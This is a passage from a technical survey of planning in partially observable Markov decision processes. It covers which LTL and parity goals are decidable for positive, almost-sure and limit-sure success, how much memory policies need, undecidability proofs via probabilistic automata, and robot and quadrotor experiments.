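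Making the automaton's choices by coin flips can make the product much smaller. Henzinger and colleagues show that for some coBüchi goals, an automaton that does this without extra memory is exponentially smaller than any deterministic coBüchi automaton. But in the limit-deterministic automaton for F G ¬b, the agent can't leave the commitment to coin flips. To accept a run without any b, the coin flips must give a positive probability of committing at some step. If b then occurs at the next step and never again, the run satisfies the formula, but the automaton rejects it with positive probability.

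## Which goals can be decided, and with how much memory

The product turns every LTL goal into a parity condition on a finite POMDP. Whether an algorithm can determine if a suitable policy exists depends on the type of parity condition and the kind of success the designer wants. For example, an algorithm can check, for any POMDP, whether some policy enters A infinitely often with probability 1, but no algorithm can do the same for the goal "from some point on, never enter B".

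### The results for each type of goal

The table covers all policies, including those with infinite memory. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger completed the columns for positive and almost-sure success in 2009. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol proved the undecidability results in the last two columns, which hold even for blind agents, in *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (2011). The remaining entry, limit-sure safety, appears in a larger table by Latha, Reji and colleagues in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026). They study models in which each transition probability has a range, and an ordinary POMDP is the special case where each range is a single number.

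| Condition | Goal patterns | Positive | Almost-sure | Limit-sure | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Reachability | reachability, reaching while avoiding, sequencing, coverage | NLOGSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| Büchi | recurrence, response | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
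| coBüchi | persistence | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Parity | recurrence mixed with "only finitely often" | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

An EXPTIME-complete problem can be solved in time exponential in the size of the input, but not in polynomial time. An NLOGSPACE-complete problem is as hard as finding a path through a directed graph, which can be done in polynomial time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every input. Particular cases of such a problem can still be simple, and this section solves several by hand.

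The input is the product of the model and the automaton, so a large automaton makes the problem harder. The problem is difficult because states are hidden. When the agent can see the state, polynomial-time algorithms solve the positive and almost-sure problems for every parity condition, and the policy needs no memory beyond the current state of the product.

A combination of patterns stays in the Büchi row as long as its automaton needs only priorities 0 and 1. "Keep visiting both A and B, and never enter D" is such a goal, so its almost-sure problem is decidable. Weakening "never enter D" to "enter D only finitely often" adds a third priority and makes the problem undecidable. Every policy that achieves the strict goal also achieves the weak one, so a designer can try the strict goal first. If the strict goal turns out to be impossible, the weak one may still be achievable.

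Sure success is stricter than success with probability 1. It requires every possible run to satisfy the goal, so it rules out even bad runs whose total probability is 0. Latha and colleagues list it as solvable in exponential time for every parity condition, but it is often too strict to be useful. In the two-room world, (H B)^ω is a possible run for an agent that always goes on, so no policy is sure to enter A even once.

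### How algorithms solve the decidable problems

An algorithm can decide almost-sure safety from belief supports alone. It starts with a list of all supports that contain only safe states. It then deletes each support from which every action might lead to a support not on the list, and repeats until nothing changes. The agent can stay safe with probability 1 exactly when its starting support is still on the list. The agent then only has to choose actions that keep its support on the list.

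Almost-sure reachability also has an exponential-time algorithm based on supports, and almost-sure recurrence reduces to it. *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2008) gives the reduction. It adds a new, recognisable state to the model, and the agent moves there with probability 1/2 whenever it leaves a target state. A strategy reaches the new state with probability 1 exactly when it visits the target infinitely often with probability 1 in the original model. The reduction fails for recurrence with positive probability, because a single visit to the target gives the agent a positive chance of reaching the new state.

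Positive reachability is much easier. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger draw an arrow from one state to another if some action can lead there, and look for a path from the start to the target. If there is a path, an agent that picks every action at random follows it with positive probability, without observing or remembering anything. If there is no path, no policy can reach the target. In the two-room world, a random agent goes to A and stops there immediately with probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8.

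Positive reachability is therefore no harder than finding a path through a graph. Because every graph is a special case of a POMDP, the two problems are equally hard, and positive reachability is NLOGSPACE-complete.

### Why supports are not enough for positive safety

Treating supports as the states of an ordinary Markov process can give the wrong answer for positive safety. In the earlier example by Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, a process enters one of two safe states that look the same. State 1 can lead to an unsafe state, but the process never leaves state 2 once it enters, so it stays safe forever with positive probability.

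The risk of becoming unsafe from {1, 2} shrinks with each safe step, because each one makes state 2 more likely. If every uncertain move has probability 1/2, the risk is 1/4 at the first step, then 1/6, 1/10 and 1/18. Treating supports as the states of a Markov process would give every visit to {1, 2} the same positive risk, and wrongly imply that the process eventually becomes unsafe with probability 1. This error occurs whatever the probabilities are, as long as they are positive.

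The correct method uses supports only to find every hidden state from which an agent that knew it was there could stay safe with probability 1. In this example, the only such state is state 2. The method then searches for a path through safe states from the start to one of these states. The agent doesn't have to know when it has arrived, because it can take the actions that make the path possible and then act as if it had arrived, and it will be right with positive probability.

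Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger prove that this method finds every case. If the agent can reach no such state, then from every state it might be in, its chance of becoming unsafe within a fixed number of steps is at least some fixed positive number. Its probability of staying safe over an infinite run is therefore 0. Positive persistence works the same way, except that the path may pass through unsafe states, since the agent has to stay safe only from some point on.

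### How much memory these policies need

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger also determined how much memory a successful policy may need, as a function of the number of states:

| Condition | Positive | Almost-sure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | exponential | exponential |
| Reachability | none with random choices, linear without | exponential |
| Büchi | no finite bound | exponential |
| coBüchi | exponential | no finite bound |
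| Parity | no finite bound | no finite bound |

One example shows why reachability can take exponential memory. An agent without informative observations starts in one of several loops, chosen at random. The numbers of states in the loops are successive primes (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). The action "tick" moves the agent one state along its loop. A second action leads to the goal from the last state of each loop and to permanent failure from anywhere else.

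The agent doesn't know which loop it is in, so it can safely use the second action only when it would be in the last state whichever loop it was in. With the six loops above, that first happens after 30,030 steps, the product of the six primes, although the loops have only 41 states between them. With the first ten primes, the loops have 129 states and the agent must count to about 6.5 billion. Random choices don't help, because a policy with too little memory still has some chance of acting at the wrong moment.

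These are worst cases. An agent patrolling the two-room world needs no memory, since it achieves G F a ∧ G F b with probability 1 by always going on.

### Almost certain, or only as close as one likes

For most goals, limit-sure success is a different problem from almost-sure success, though the two sound alike. Suppose the agent in the two-room world has to visit both rooms and then stop, which is the goal F a ∧ F b ∧ F e. If it stops after k room visits, it fails with probability 2^(1−k), as calculated earlier, so it can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as desired by making enough visits before it stops.

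No policy succeeds with probability 1, however, because any policy that stops has some chance of stopping too early. Like "enter A at least once, and then stop", the goal is limit-surely but not almost-surely achievable. Even an agent with no memory can make its probability of failure arbitrarily small. If it stops with probability p in each room, it fails with probability 2p/(1 + p), which is about 2% for p = 0.01 and approaches 0 as p does.

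Safety is the exception, because an agent that can make the risk small enough can also remove it. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol prove this for blind agents, and the same reasoning works for other POMDPs. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability in a model with n states. Any danger that can arise within k steps has a probability of at least ηᵏ, so a policy whose total risk is below η^(2ⁿ) cannot face any danger in its first 2ⁿ steps. There are fewer than 2ⁿ supports, so by then a support must have repeated, and the agent can safely repeat the actions between the two occurrences forever. In a model with four states and probabilities of 1/2 and 1, if some policy stays safe with probability greater than 65,535/65,536, then some policy stays safe with probability 1.

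For reachability there is no such threshold, and no algorithm can decide in general whether the best probability is 1. The proof uses probabilistic automata.

### Undecidability from probabilistic automata

A probabilistic automaton reads a finite word letter by letter and moves at random, with probabilities that depend on its current state and the letter. It accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state, so each word has an acceptance probability. Fijalkow (2014), in *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?*, traces the model to Rabin in 1963.

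A probabilistic automaton is a POMDP whose observations carry no information. Its letters are the actions, and a word is a plan that the agent fixes in advance because it will learn nothing along the way. If room A stands for the accepting states, the agent achieves the goal "stop directly from A" exactly when the automaton accepts the sequence of actions before "stop". Any problem that is undecidable for probabilistic automata is therefore undecidable for POMDPs too.

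The basic question is whether an automaton accepts some word with a probability above a given threshold. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, credits the first proof that this is undecidable to Nasu and Honda in 1969, although many authors attribute it to Paz. The proof starts from the Post correspondence problem, which is also undecidable. Given a list of pairs of words, the task is to find a sequence of pairs, with repetition allowed, in which the first words joined together equal the second words joined together. For the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), taking the first pair and then the second gives "aba" both ways.

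An automaton can check such a sequence because probabilities can store words as numbers. Rote writes each word as a decimal fraction, with 11 for one letter and 12 for the other. If the joined words are v and w, his construction computes

10^(−2|v|)/99 − (0.v − 0.w)²,

where |v| is the number of digits in v. This is positive exactly when v and w are equal. With only the first pair above, v is 11 and w is 1112, and the result is about 0.0000010 − 0.0000014, which is negative. With both pairs, v and w are both 111211, the second term is 0 and the result is positive. Further steps turn this number into an acceptance probability that exceeds 1/7 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

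Rote's automaton has only seven states, and only its starting distribution changes from puzzle to puzzle. So there is a single world with seven hidden states, whose probabilities the agent knows, for which no algorithm can decide from the starting belief whether some plan has more than a 1/7 chance of ending in the right state.

A computer can try longer and longer plans, and it will eventually find one that beats the threshold if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and no general method can determine when to stop.

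In Rote's construction, the margin above the threshold can be extremely small, but Baier and colleagues quote a result by Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) showing that even an approximate answer cannot always be computed. Suppose an automaton is guaranteed either to accept some word with probability at least 0.99 or to accept every word with probability at most 0.01. No algorithm can always tell which is the case. The same is true if 0.01 is replaced by any ε between 0 and 1/2, and 0.99 by 1 − ε.

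### Turning a threshold into a question about probability 1

A construction by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol, adapted from a proof by Gimbert and Oualhadj, shows that limit-sure reachability is also undecidable. In the construction, a blind agent is in one of two games, with probability 1/2 each, and doesn't know which. In both games it tosses a coin that lands heads with probability x. It can't see the coin, and it can end a round of tosses at any time.

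- In the first game, the agent wins if it ever ends a round in which every toss was heads. If it stops playing before that, it loses.
- In the second game, the agent loses if it ever ends a round in which every toss was tails. If it stops playing before that, it wins.

In a round of n tosses, the agent wins the first game with probability xⁿ and loses the second with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. If x is at most 1/2, the agent is at least as likely to lose the second game as to win the first, whatever rounds it chooses, so its overall probability of success is at most 1/2.

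If x is above 1/2, long rounds favour the agent, because xⁿ becomes many times larger than (1 − x)ⁿ. For x = 0.6, an agent that plays 16,400 rounds of 16 tosses each wins the first game with probability about 0.990 and the second with probability about 0.993. More and longer rounds bring both probabilities as close to 1 as desired. The best overall probability therefore jumps from at most 1/2 to 1 as x passes 1/2.

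The last step replaces the coin with a probabilistic automaton. For each toss, the agent chooses a word, and the toss counts as heads if the automaton accepts the word. The agent can then succeed limit-surely exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2, and no algorithm can decide whether such a word exists.

*Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (2017) notes that the problem remains undecidable even when every probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. In *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata*, Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj (2011) prove that it is undecidable even for automata with only one random transition. They also identify a large class, the leaktight automata, for which it is decidable.

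### Goals that need infinite memory

"Visit both rooms, then stop" becomes a different problem if the task starts again each time. Suppose that the action "report" replaces "stop". It takes the agent back to the hall and starts a new round. A report is false if the agent hasn't visited both rooms since the previous report, but nobody tells the agent when this happens. The goal is to report infinitely often and to make only finitely many false reports. With r for "a report has just been made" and f for "it was false", the formula is

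G F r ∧ F G ¬f.

It needs three priorities: 1 for a false report, 2 for a true one and 3 for everything else.

The agent can achieve this goal with probability 1 by visiting n + 1 rooms in round n before it reports. The report in round n is then false with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number of false reports over all rounds is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. This is finite, so the probability of infinitely many false reports is 0.

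This policy has to count to higher and higher numbers, so no finite memory is enough for it. Every finite-memory policy achieves the goal with probability 0. A deterministic policy with m memory states receives only two observations, "hall" and "room", so after at most 2m steps without a report, it must repeat a combination of memory state and observation. What the agent sees doesn't depend on which rooms it enters, so it would then repeat the same actions forever and never report again. A policy that keeps reporting therefore visits at most m rooms per round, and each report is false with probability at least 2^(1−m). This bound is the same in every round, so infinitely many reports are false with probability 1. A randomized policy also fails, because its chance of a false report in each round stays above some fixed positive number.

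The gap between 1 and 0 overstates the practical difference. An agent that always visits 20 rooms makes one false report in about 524,000, which may be good enough for any real purpose, but the formula doesn't distinguish it from an agent whose reports are all false.

Rounds don't have to grow as fast as n + 1. About 1 + 2 log₂ n rooms in round n are enough, because the chance of a false report is then about 1/n², and these chances have a finite sum. In round one million, the agent visits only 41 rooms. With 1 + log₂ n rooms, the chance is about 1/n. These chances have an infinite sum and the rounds are independent, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many false reports.

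Success can therefore depend on the exact transition probabilities, unlike almost-sure success with a finite-memory policy. If "go" led to A with probability 0.9 instead of 1/2, the policy with 1 + 2 log₂ n rooms would fail because its chance of a false report would shrink only as n^(−0.3). The policy with n + 1 rooms would still work, making about eight false reports in total on average.

Infinite memory can also matter for a plain Büchi condition. Suppose a single false report counts as failure, so the goal is G F r ∧ G ¬f. An agent that visits n + 10 rooms in round n succeeds with probability above 0.998, because its chances of a false report add up to 1/512. It can't succeed with probability 1, since the first report may be false. An agent with finite memory again succeeds with probability 0.

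### Why recurrence and persistence are undecidable

Baier and colleagues use growing rounds of this kind to prove that positive success is undecidable for Büchi conditions. They start from the guarantee described above that, for some ε below 1/2, a probabilistic automaton either accepts some word with probability above 1 − ε or accepts every word with probability at most ε.

The agent plays infinitely many rounds, and in each it runs the automaton several times on words of its choice. The rounds must meet two requirements. First, with positive probability, the automaton accepts at least once in every round, which favours long rounds. Second, if a coin that lands heads with probability ε is tossed once for each run of the automaton, then with probability 1 there is some round in which all the tosses are tails, which favours short rounds.

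If the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1 − ε, the agent can use that word every time. The automaton then rejects k times in a row with probability below εᵏ, while the coin lands tails k times in a row with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. The agent can meet both requirements if the sum of εᵏ over all rounds is finite and the sum of (1 − ε)ᵏ is infinite, where k is the length of each round. Baier and colleagues give a suitable sequence of round lengths: two rounds of length 1, four of length 2, eight of length 3 and so on. For any λ, the sum of λᵏ over all rounds is then 2λ + (2λ)² + (2λ)³ + …, which is finite exactly when λ is below 1/2.

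If the automaton accepts each word with probability at most ε, it is at least as likely to reject throughout a round as the coin is to land tails throughout. Rounds short enough for the second requirement are then too short for the first, so the agent can meet both requirements only in the first case. Baier and colleagues combine the two requirements into one Büchi condition that some sequence of actions satisfies with positive probability exactly when both can be met. An algorithm that decides whether a Büchi condition can be satisfied with positive probability would therefore determine which case holds, which no algorithm can do.

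Almost-sure persistence is undecidable for a related reason. F G ¬b has probability 1 exactly when G F b has probability 0, so the question for a blind agent is whether some plan gives G F b probability 0. Baier and colleagues show how to turn any probabilistic Büchi automaton into another that accepts with positive probability exactly the sequences that the first accepts with probability 0. An algorithm for almost-sure persistence would therefore also decide whether some plan gives G F b positive probability, which is undecidable. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger add, citing a result by Gimbert, that both problems stay undecidable if the agent may choose its actions at random.

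These two proofs rely on policies whose rounds grow without limit, which no real controller can carry out. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol show that if only finite-memory policies are allowed, the positive and almost-sure problems become decidable for every parity condition. The quantitative problem and limit-sure reachability stay undecidable even then, because the proofs for finite words use only finite plans. Asadi and colleagues show that both become decidable if the model sometimes reveals its hidden state.

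## Finding finite-memory policies that succeed with probability 1

Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol give an algorithm that decides whether some finite-memory policy satisfies a given parity goal with probability 1. Without the memory limit, this problem is undecidable. They prove that the finite-memory problem is EXPTIME-complete, both for probability 1 and for positive probability. Even with many priorities, the problem is therefore in the same complexity class as almost-sure reachability.

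When the answer is yes, the algorithm also constructs a policy. When the answer is no for a Büchi goal, no policy succeeds almost surely, because finite memory is always enough for these goals. When the answer is no for persistence, or for a mixture of recurrence and persistence, a policy with infinite memory might still succeed almost surely. Success can also be likely when the answer is no. For example, the answer is no for "Enter A at least once, and then stop", although this goal is limit-surely achievable.

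### What happens once the policy is fixed

If a policy has a finite set M of memory states, the hidden state and the memory state together form a Markov chain with at most |S| · |M| states. With probability 1, this chain eventually enters a recurrent class, a set of pairs that it never leaves and in which it visits every pair infinitely often. The run then meets the goal exactly when the smallest priority in that class is even. The policy therefore succeeds with probability 1 exactly when this condition holds for every reachable recurrent class, and with positive probability exactly when it holds for at least one.

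In the two-room world, a policy that always goes on needs only one memory state, and its only recurrent class contains H, A and B. For G F a, room A has priority 0, so the policy succeeds with probability 1. For F G ¬b, room B has priority 1 and the other states have priority 2, so the policy fails with probability 1.

Checking a given policy is easy, but there are infinitely many finite-memory policies, so an algorithm needs a limit on how much memory could be useful. For almost-sure reachability and recurrence, remembering the belief support is enough. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol show that this is not enough for persistence.

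### Six states that the belief support cannot tell apart

Their example has a starting state and six other states, X, X′, Y, Y′, Z and Z′. The first move leads to each of the six with probability 1/6. All six look the same, and the agent must enter Y and Y′ only finitely often. In this example, a and b are the names of the two actions:

| State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to |
|---|---|---|
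| X | X′ | Y |
| X′ | Y′ | X |
| Z | Y | Z′ |
| Z′ | Z | Y′ |
| Y | X or Z, 1/2 each | X or Z, 1/2 each |
| Y′ | X′ or Z′, 1/2 each | X′ or Z′, 1/2 each |

Under either action, each of the six states can be reached in one step from some other state, so the belief support contains all six after the first move and never changes. A policy based only on the support must therefore always choose a, always choose b, or choose between them at random with fixed probabilities. In each case all six states form a single recurrent class, so the agent enters Y and Y′ infinitely often with probability 1. An agent that always chooses a is in Y or Y′ for two steps out of every five, and one that chooses each action with probability 1/2 is there for one step in three.

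Alternating between a and b succeeds with probability 1. If the agent is in X when it is about to choose a, then a moves it to X′, b moves it back to X, and this repeats forever. If it is in Z′ when it is about to choose a, it moves back and forth between Z′ and Z. An agent in X, X′, Z or Z′ at the wrong point in the alternation moves to Y or Y′ next. From there it has a 1/2 chance of entering one of the safe loops. The expected total number of visits to Y and Y′ is 4/3.

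This policy needs two memory states, one for each action. The agent never learns whether it has entered a loop or which loop it is in.

The full belief contains the information that the support lacks. After the first move and one choice of a, the agent's belief is 1/4 each for X′ and Z, 1/6 each for Y and Y′, and 1/12 each for X and Z′. Choosing a again would lead to Y or Y′ with probability 1/2, compared with 1/6 for b. An agent that always chose the less risky action would therefore alternate too. But an algorithm can't search through all beliefs one by one, because there are infinitely many.

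The failure also occurs when the agent can see the bad states. In a second version of the example, Y and Y′ each lead to a new state B with probability 1/3, and the agent recognises B when it arrives. The process then returns from B to the six states at random. The goal is now to enter B only finitely often, which is a visible goal. Policies based on the support still fail with probability 1, while alternation still succeeds and enters B 0.5 times on average.

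If the agent can't leave B, the example also covers recurrence with positive probability. Alternation then keeps the agent out of B forever with probability 2/3, but under every support-based policy it ends up in B. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014) uses the same six states to show that the support is also not enough when the goal is a long-run average reward of 1.

### Why the exact probabilities do not matter

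Recurrent classes explain the robustness to wrong probabilities mentioned earlier. The possible transitions alone determine which recurrent classes the chain can reach and which states those classes contain. If the probabilities change but the possible transitions stay the same, no finite-memory policy gains or loses almost-sure success, so a "no" answer is as robust as a "yes".

Suppose that in the six-state example, Y leads to X with probability 0.99 instead of 1/2, and Y′ leads to X′ with probability 0.99. Alternation still succeeds with probability 1, but the agent may take much longer to settle down, because the expected number of visits to Y and Y′ rises from 4/3 to about 34.

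Leaving a transition out of the model is a more serious error. Suppose each action has the effect of the other with probability 1/1000. Even inside a safe loop, every step now carries a small risk of entering Y or Y′. An agent that alternates enters them about twice in every thousand steps, forever, so its probability of success falls from 1 to 0. No other policy can do better, because neither action is ever completely safe. A designer who relies on almost-sure analysis therefore has to include every possible failure, even if its probability is only roughly estimated.

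Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol give this robustness as one reason to require success with probability 1. Another is that a designer who accepts a lower probability has to choose a threshold, which is hard to justify when the model simplifies the real system.

The probabilities may even change from step to step, as long as every possible transition keeps a probability above some fixed positive number. The argument fails if a probability can fall to 0, which Latha and colleagues allow in their models with ranges of probabilities, where the environment can choose new values at every step. They prove that planning in such a model is equivalent to playing a game against the environment. *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014) shows that the finite-memory problem remains EXPTIME-complete even against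 an opponent who sees the full state.

### Reducing every goal to persistence

The algorithm first turns the parity goal into a coBüchi goal on a larger model. The space-shuttle problem described earlier illustrates this step. It assigns priority 3 to travelling, 2 to a delivery and 1 to a bump.

The new model contains two copies of the old one, plus a final state that counts as success. The shuttle starts in the upper copy and never observes which copy it is in.

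- In the upper copy, travelling is bad. After each delivery, the run moves to the final state with probability 1/2. After each bump, it moves to the lower copy with probability 1/2.
- In the lower copy, bumps are bad and everything else is good.

The new goal is to visit bad states only finitely often. A shuttle that keeps delivering and eventually stops bumping achieves this with probability 1, because the run either reaches the final state or stays in the lower copy without any more bumps. If there is some chance that the shuttle stops delivering, the run might still be in the upper copy at that point and would then stay in bad states forever. If there is some chance that the shuttle bumps infinitely often, the run might move to the lower copy before a delivery ends it, and every later bump would be bad. In both cases the policy does not succeed with probability 1 in the new model.

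For a goal with priorities 0 to 2n + 1, the construction needs n + 1 copies. In copy i, each state with a priority below 2i leads to the next copy down with probability 1/2. The run therefore settles in one copy, where the algorithm only has to distinguish priority 2i, priority 2i + 1 and everything else.

The reduction preserves whether a policy succeeds with probability 1, but it can change the probability when it is below 1. A shuttle that makes two deliveries, then bumps, and repeats this forever succeeds with probability 0 in the original model. In the new model it succeeds with probability 6/7, because one of the early deliveries will probably end the run. A planner therefore can't use this reduction to estimate success probabilities.

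### What the agent needs to remember

Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol next show that any successful finite-memory policy, however large, can be compressed to a known size. For each memory state of the original policy, they record two facts about its pairing with every hidden state: whether the pair already belongs to a recurrent class, and which sets of priorities occur in the recurrent classes that the chain can still reach from it. The compressed policy remembers this record and the current belief support. It merges all memory states with the same record and chooses at random among all the actions that the original policy might take in any of them.

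The main part of the proof shows that merging does not open new routes back to the bad states, even though it gives the agent more actions to choose from. As the run continues, a pair in a recurrent class is always followed by another such pair, and the collection of reachable priority sets can only shrink. Once the run enters a recurrent class, only the priorities of that class can occur.

For a coBüchi goal, the compressed policy has size at most 2^(6|S|), where |S| is the number of states in the product of the model and the automaton. This bound is the product of three factors. The first is the number of belief supports, which is at most 2^|S|. The recurrence record has one yes-or-no entry for each hidden state, which gives another factor of 2^|S|. A coBüchi goal has two priorities, so there are four sets of priorities and 16 possible collections of such sets for each hidden state, which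 gives a factor of 16^|S|. For a parity goal with d priorities, the bound is 2^(3d|S|).

These are worst-case bounds. For the six-state example, which has seven states including the start, the bound is 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion memory states, but two are enough. Some goals do need exponential memory, as with the agent that counts its way around loops of prime length, so no bound could be much smaller in general.

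In the six-state example, the two memory states of the alternating policy have the same belief support but different recurrence records. The hidden states in a recurrent class are X and Z′ when a is next, and X′ and Z when b is next. A policy that remembers only the support merges the two memory states, so it loses the recurrence record it needs and chooses between a and b at random.

### Solving the enlarged model

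The bound makes the problem decidable, because an algorithm could try every policy up to that size, but this would take doubly exponential time. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol avoid this by putting the memory into the model. In the enlarged model, the agent observes its own memory state and chooses the next one as well as the next action. The agent then needs no other memory, so the algorithm only has to look for a memoryless policy.

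For a coBüchi goal, we can think of the recurrence record as a set of marks on hidden states. A mark on state s means that if the agent is in s now, it will never enter a bad state again. The agent chooses the marks. If it takes an action that could lead from a marked state to a bad one, or fails to mark a possible successor of a marked state, it goes to a losing state that it can't leave.

The algorithm then finds the observations from which the agent can avoid the losing state forever. Within that part of the model, it checks whether the agent can reach a marked hidden state with probability 1, even without knowing when it has arrived.

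In the six-state example, suppose the agent has marked X and Z′. It can't choose b, since b leads from X to Y. If it chooses a, it has to mark X′ and Z next, the successors of the marked states. After that it can't choose a, and b takes it back to the original marks. It therefore has to alternate between a and b. From any unmarked state, the agent has a 1/2 chance of entering a marked one each time it leaves Y or Y′, so it eventually reaches one with probability 1.

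Some other ways of marking states, including marking none, satisfy the rules but don't solve the problem. For example, the agent could mark only X when a is next and only X′ when b is next. But it might then end up moving between Z and Z′ forever, so it wouldn't reach a marked state with probability 1.

The two calculations take linear and quadratic time in the size of the enlarged model. That model is exponentially larger than the original, so the whole algorithm runs in time 2^O(d|S|).

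### The robot experiments of 2014

The robotics paper by Chatterjee and colleagues turned this algorithm into the first practical tool for almost-sure LTL goals in POMDPs. Even the smallest space-shuttle problem has 23 states after the reduction to coBüchi, so the theoretical bound allows more than 10⁴¹ memory states. Two heuristics made the search feasible:

- The program stores the recurrence record only for hidden states in the current belief support, because the agent can't be in any of the others.
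- It drops the list of reachable priority sets. Under a policy that succeeds with probability 1 for a coBüchi goal, every reachable recurrent class contains only good states, so the list is always the same.

With these changes, the running time is exponential in the size of the largest reachable belief support, not in the number of states. A support of ten states has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of marks, however large the model is. Without the heuristics, the program could not solve any of the test problems.

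The paper's most detailed tests use two office buildings, Hallway and Hallway 2, and three mazes. In Hallway, the robot can be in 15 places and face four directions. It can go forward, turn left or turn right, and each action fails with probability 0.2. Its sensors detect only whether a wall is immediately ahead, behind or to either side, and it doesn't know where it starts or which way it is facing. In the mazes, the robot moves reliably, but it sees nothing except four marked areas, and it starts at random in one of several places.

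The table gives the number of states in the product and the running time for each goal. The areas are called A, B, C and D.

| Goal | Hallway | Hallway 2 | Maze A | Maze B | Maze C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach D | 120 states, 0.7 s | 184, 1.2 s | 169, 23 s | 154, 16 s | 110, 1.1 s |
| Visit A, then B, then D, and avoid C | 276, 1.9 s | 436, 2.5 s | 371, 66 s | 380, 103 s | 267, 1.6 s |
| Visit A, B and C in any order | 453, 2.5 s | 709, 5.0 s | 573, 59 s | 641, 84 s | 439, 1.4 s |
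| Visit A and C infinitely often | 185, 1.2 s | 281, 2.0 s | 267, 34 s | 254, 25 s | 200, 0.8 s |
| Visit A and D infinitely often, B and C only finitely often | 180, 5.0 s | 276, 20 s | 263, 608 s | 258, 668 s | 116, 1.2 s |

Coverage always gives the largest model, because its automaton has eight states. But recurrence with avoidance takes longest in four of the five environments, even though its models are less than half the size. It is the only one of these goals that needs three priorities, so the reduction to coBüchi makes two copies of the model. In Maze B, 258 states become 517. The robot can't observe which copy it is in, so its belief supports can also double in size, and the running time is exponential in that size. For the other goals, the reduction adds only one state.

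In the remaining tests, uncertainty also affected the running time more than size did. The program took 15 seconds to solve the largest version of the problem in which a rover samples rocks for fuel, although the model has 3,921 states. The rover always knows its own position and is unsure only about which rocks are useful. In another test, an agent in a maze with 23 states has to keep finding cheese and eventually stop eating poison. Each time it finds the cheese, it starts again in a random place. As the number of possible starting places increased, the running time rose from 0.22 to 0.72 and then 6.63 seconds, although the maze stayed the same size.

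The space shuttle problem shows the same effect. Adding distance between the stations makes the shuttle's position less certain. The time roughly quadrupled with every two states added, from 0.07 seconds for the original 11-state problem to 0.24 seconds with 13 states and 1.01 seconds with 15.

The team ran all these tests on a quad-core computer with 8 GB of memory. Later planners, which approximate the highest probability of success, have handled far larger models.

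### A quadrotor that must avoid a moving agent

Svoreňová and colleagues applied the algorithm to a real quadrotor in 2015. The quadrotor had to keep surveying two opposite corners of a grid, A and B, without ever hovering directly above an agent on the ground. It can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is, and its movements are reliable. The ground agent moves at random to a neighbouring square or stays put. A downward-facing camera covers the quadrotor's square and the eight squares around it.

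The study compared two ways of processing the camera image. The precise camera reports exactly which of the nine squares the ground agent is in. The coarse camera reports only a quadrant, such as north-west. If the agent is directly north of the quadrotor, the coarse camera reports north-west or north-east, with probability 1/2 each. The three scenarios were:

1. The coarse camera, with a ground agent that can go anywhere.
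2. The coarse camera, with a ground agent that can't enter the corners of the grid.
3. The precise camera, with a ground agent that can go anywhere.

In the first scenario, the quadrotor can't succeed even with positive probability. The difficulty arises in the corners. Suppose that the quadrotor is in the south-east corner and the camera reports north-west. The ground agent may be in the square to the west or the square to the north, since the camera can give this report in both cases. Every action is then risky, because the quadrotor may fly directly over the agent if it goes west or north, and the agent may move into the corner if the quadrotor stays there.

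The quadrotor can always escape when it is away from the corners, but the ground agent can drive it into one. Whenever the agent is in view, the quadrotor has at most two safe actions, and both may take it towards a corner. On an endless patrol, the ground agent will eventually trap the quadrotor by chance with probability 1, even though it is not trying to catch it.

Either change from the other scenarios solves the problem. If the ground agent can't enter the corners, the quadrotor can wait there safely. With the precise camera, a quadrotor in the south-east corner can wait until the agent moves to the square on one side, then leave through the square on the other.

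To make the calculation feasible, the team also simplified the model. When the quadrotor is in a corner, its camera covers only four squares of a 5 × 5 grid, so an unseen ground agent may be in any of the other 21. The simplified model doesn't track the agent while it is out of view, and lets it reappear as if it could have moved anywhere in the meantime. This makes the agent more powerful than in the original model, so any policy that succeeds in the simplified model also succeeds in the original. The reverse need not be true, but the team notes that the argument about the corners also rules out success in the original model of the first scenario.

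The algorithm's policies can contain many redundant memory states, so Svoreňová and colleagues added a step that merges memory states with equivalent behaviour. For the 5 × 5 grid, this reduced the policy for the second scenario from 2,033 memory states to 1,287. For the third scenario the reduction was only from 711 to 703, because the precise camera leaves less uncertainty to track. The table gives the running times and the sizes of the reduced policies:

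| Grid | Coarse camera, agent unrestricted | Coarse camera, agent kept out of corners | Precise camera, agent unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 279 s, no policy | 326 s, 1,287 memory states | 20 s, 703 memory states |
| 6 × 6 | 323 s, no policy | 582 s, 2,012 | 30 s, 1,052 |
| 7 × 7 | 611 s, no policy | 934 s, 2,887 | 47 s, 1,419 |
| 8 × 8 | out of memory | out of memory | 79 s, 1,964 |

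On the 8 × 8 grid, the program ran out of memory in both scenarios with the coarse camera but solved the one with the precise camera in just over a minute. The better sensor thus made planning much easier, as well as making the goal achievable.

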